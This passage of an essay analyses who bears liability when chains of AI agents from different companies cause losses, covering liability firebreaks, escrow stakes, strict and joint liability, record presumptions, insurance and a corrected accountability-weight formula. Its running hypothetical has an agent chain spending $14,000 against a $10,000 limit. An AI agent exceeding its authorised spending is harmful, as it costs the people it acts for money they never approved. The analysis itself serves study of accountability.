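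An incomplete record makes a crumple zone more likely. Suppose an employee at the buyer approved the purchase after B summarised it as "server parts, within budget". The log holds the employee's name, the time and a click on "approve", but nothing from the exchange between B and C. The employee's approval is therefore the best-documented step, even though the employee understood least about what happened.

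*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against adding people to delegation chains merely to absorb liability. It recommends making reviewers stop and justify risky decisions, but not so often that they approve everything automatically. Reviewers also need the right information. An employee may fairly be held responsible for approving the supplier's $14,000 quote if they saw it and had time to reject it, but an employee shown only B's summary has been put there to absorb liability.

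### Responsibility for the decision to delegate

Matthias's argument concerns control over the machine's particular act. The company using the machine usually controls earlier decisions, including whether to use it, what it may spend and whom it may deal with, and can be held responsible for those.

Matthias partly allows for this in a footnote, where he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without an adequate warning. Thompson's view of ignorance supports the same conclusion. The buyer could have predicted that an agent would sometimes leave out a condition, even if it couldn't have predicted what B would write at 10:05. If the buyer let B commit its money anyway, it took that risk in exchange for cheaper purchasing.

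Making a company pay for a loss doesn't require blaming it, though it may seem harsh if the company took every reasonable precaution. People often conflate responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Cooper and colleagues point out that a society can designate someone as accountable because they have the money to pay, can explain what happened, or hold a particular position. The buyer's purchasing department may be blameless and still be the right one to explain why B had an unlogged channel.

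The more serious difficulty is that everyone in the chain made a choice like this. The buyer chose to use B, the broker chose to use C, and the supplier chose to let D accept orders. Holding companies responsible for delegating ensures that somebody is answerable, which largely closes Matthias's gap. But it doesn't determine which company should pay, so the problem of many hands remains.

### Liability firebreaks

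*Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, proposes to settle who is responsible before work begins. It starts from the principle that liability follows the contracts. If the buyer loses money because of a subcontractor the broker hired, the buyer claims from the broker. The broker can't avoid that claim by blaming the subcontractor, but it can then claim from the subcontractor itself.

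In a long chain, the paper would add liability firebreaks. At a predefined point, an agent must do one of two things:

- **Accept liability** for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user against other agents' failures.
- **Stop** and ask the human principal to renew its authority.

A sensible place for a firebreak in the purchase is just before C commits any money. The broker could accept liability by signing a statement such as "We will arrange this purchase for at most $10,000 and answer for anyone we involve." If the bill came to $14,000, the buyer could then claim $4,000 from the broker without finding out whether C ignored the limit or another agent misled it. If the broker didn't accept liability, C would have to stop at 10:20, show the buyer the $14,000 quote and wait.

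The signed statement matters because a firebreak covers only what happens after it. If the broker promised only to carry out "B's instructions", the companies would again be arguing about what those instructions were. A good firebreak replaces the record of a whole chain with one short document, which the companies still have to keep.

Firebreaks belong mainly at the boundaries between companies. The buyer runs B, so no money would change hands if B accepted liability towards the buyer. Firebreaks also suit irreversible actions, for which *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter ones. A payment might need a firebreak, but a request for price quotes hardly does. If every hop had one and every agent chose to stop and ask, the buyer's staff would tire of the requests, as they would of constant token renewals.

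A broker will charge for accepting liability. If its agents overspend by $4,000 on 2% of orders, the expected cost is $80 an order. The broker can estimate and reduce that rate better than the buyer can. If it has no idea how reliable its subcontractors are, it should probably stop and ask. This is only a proposal, and the paper reports no test of it.

### Who stands behind an agent with no assets?

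The paper describes the agent itself as accepting liability, but an agent owns nothing that a court could take. The operator has to make the promise to accept liability, and it may be a company with only $500 to pay damages.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that whoever takes on a task should first pay a stake into escrow, held by a third party or an automated contract. They get the stake back if nobody complains within a set period. The customer has to put up a matching sum to complain, and if software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.

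Unlike the identity deposits for Moltbook's agents, this stake could be large enough to cover the job. But a buyer that has already lost $4,000 would have to find more money to complain, and discover the problem before the complaint period ends. In the Medicare case, the victim heard nothing for 83 days. Once the period has ended, the paper's only remedy is a lower reputation score for the operator.

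Escrow and firebreaks also depend on agreements between the companies involved, so they may do nothing for outsiders. In the boiler example, a homeowner used company X's assistant, and company Y's agent changed the pressure using a setting from an agent that company Z ran. The leak cost €9,000. Lawmakers could choose among several default rules for a case where the messages between Y's agent and Z's agent are missing and the homeowner had agreed no special terms with any of the companies.

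**Strict liability for the deployer** would make a company pay for harm its agent causes even if the company was careful. With three deployers, the rule has to specify which one pays. The best candidate is Y, whose agent took the last step before the damage. The homeowner would only have to show that Y's agent changed the pressure and that the change caused the leak. The rule would also give Y a reason to limit the pressure its agent can set. But Y might pay for Z's mistake and have no evidence to help it recover the money.

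**Joint liability** would work like the European Union's rule for defective products, with each liable company owing the homeowner the full €9,000. This helps most if one of the companies is bankrupt. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held both defendants liable when the decisive evidence was missing. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so each hunter was liable unless he could show the pellet wasn't his.

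But both hunters had been careless, while X may only have passed on a request, so making it liable for the whole loss would be hard to justify. Joint liability also encourages claimants to pursue the richest company and could discourage large companies from dealing with small ones that might not be able to pay their share.

**A presumption about missing records** would require a court to assume that the missing record would have counted against the company that should have kept it. In 1722, an English court used similar reasoning against a goldsmith whose shop had kept the stones from a jewel found by a chimney sweep's boy. Because the goldsmith didn't produce the stones, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. The European Union's new liability rules already penalise a company that withholds evidence, but this presumption would also cover a company that never made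 the record.

If the broker had a duty to keep B's message, the court would assume that the message included the $10,000 limit, and the broker would owe $4,000 unless it could prove otherwise. This rule gives companies a good reason to keep logs, but it has gaps. If both companies should have kept the message and neither did, the presumptions cancel out. A company whose log proves its guilt also loses nothing by deleting it, so the law would need a separate penalty for deliberate deletion. Companies would also be more tempted to forge favourable records, which makes signed receipts more important.

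**Insurance** can pay the homeowner, depending on the policy. Liability insurance for Y pays only if Y is liable, so the missing messages could block a claim. The homeowner's own policy might cover a leak regardless of who caused it. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the companies, and it can afford a longer dispute than the homeowner. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

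Insurance is cheap when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 heating companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a €9,000 leak. The insurer expects to pay €900,000 a year, or €90 per company. If a fifth of the companies use agents built on the same model, one bad update could cause 2,000 leaks, costing €18 million. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of such shared failures when many agents depend on a few models. Insurers would therefore need to know which model each customer uses, and might limit their total coverage for any one model.

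The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the homeowner must show | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for Y | Y's agent changed the pressure and caused the leak | Whether Y can recover anything from Z |
| Joint liability | A legal basis for holding each company liable | How the companies divide the loss |
| Presumption about records | Who should have kept the missing record | What to do if both companies should have kept it |
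| Homeowner's insurance | The policy covers the leak | Who was responsible |

Strict liability for Y, with compulsory insurance, looks best for the homeowner, who can identify Y and prove what its agent did. The presumption is better suited to the later dispute between Y and Z, because companies can choose what to log and the homeowner can't. Joint liability would be a useful backup if Y and its insurer couldn't pay, as long as it covered only companies that helped choose the setting.

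The case for strict liability is weaker when the loss is purely financial and both sides are companies. The buyer and the broker can negotiate their own terms, including a firebreak. Of these rules, only the victim's own insurance helps when nobody can identify the operator, as in Shambaugh's case. Many countries have funds that compensate people injured by untraced drivers, and a levy on agents' operators could pay for something similar. Such a fund would be easier to run for physical damage, such as a burst boiler, than for harm to someone's reputation.

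### Can a formula divide the loss?

If several companies are liable, they still have to decide how much each one pays. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026), a paper on how much authority agents should hand over, includes a formula for dividing responsibility along a delegation chain.

Each handover has a delegation degree between 0 and 1. At 0, the receiving agent only makes a recommendation, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the agent's choice with a baseline, such as a person's choice. Sun mainly proposes that a system lower the degree when risk rises. In a planned medical test, for instance, a degree above 0.70 would count as unsafe for a severely ill patient.

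An agent's accountability weight is the authority that reached it multiplied by the fraction it kept. Suppose the degrees in the purchase were 0.9 from A to B and 0.5 from C to D. Nobody recorded the handover from B to C, so its degree is an unknown number, x. The weights are:

- A: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- B: 0.9 × (1 − x)
- C: 0.9 × x × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45x
- D: 0.9 × x × 0.5 = 0.45x

Sun's formula begins with the first agent to receive authority, so it leaves out A's weight. Without A, the weights sum to 0.9(1 − x) + 0.45x + 0.45x = 0.9, not to one as Sun claims. In any chain, the terms cancel until only the first delegation degree is left, but Sun writes 1 in its place in the proof. Adding the share that A kept makes the weights sum to one.

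With that correction, the missing handover leaves a wide range of possible answers:

| Degree from B to C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| x = 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

B's share could be anything from 0 to 0.9 because the formula depends on the missing record. Since the buyer runs both A and B, its part of the $4,000 could be anywhere from $400 to the full amount.

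Sun also derives an upper limit on any one agent's weight. If the largest degree in a chain is 0.9, the limit after three hops is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. One step of the proof is wrong, because it implies that B's weight can't exceed 0.09, although it reaches 0.9 when x is 0. The final limit still holds because no agent after A can receive more authority than the largest degree, which by itself gives a tighter limit of 0.9. Sun plans to check the limit on 10,000 random chains but reports no experimental results yet, and that check wouldn't reveal the mistake in the proof's sum.

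These weights wouldn't be shares of blame even if the algebra were corrected. Nissenbaum, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, treats blame as a combination of causing harm and being at fault. The weights measure how much of the decision each agent made, but not whether it decided badly. Suppose B hands the whole decision to C, so x is 1, but doesn't pass on the limit. B's mistake caused the overspend, yet B's weight is zero, while D gets 0.45 for accepting what looked like a valid order.

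An operator could exploit this by having its agent pass on all its authority, which would reduce the agent's weight to zero. Under the contract rule in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, though, handing over the work doesn't remove responsibility for it. It is also unclear what a degree of 0.5 would mean for C's order, because a system can blend two investment portfolios but must either buy the server parts or not.

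The companies could still agree to use such weights, since a contract can divide a loss however they like, but a fixed split would be easier to apply. For example, the buyer and the broker might agree to each pay half of any overspend they can't explain, unless one of them produces a signed copy of the instruction. Each would then lose $2,000 on this purchase, which would give both a reason to save future messages.
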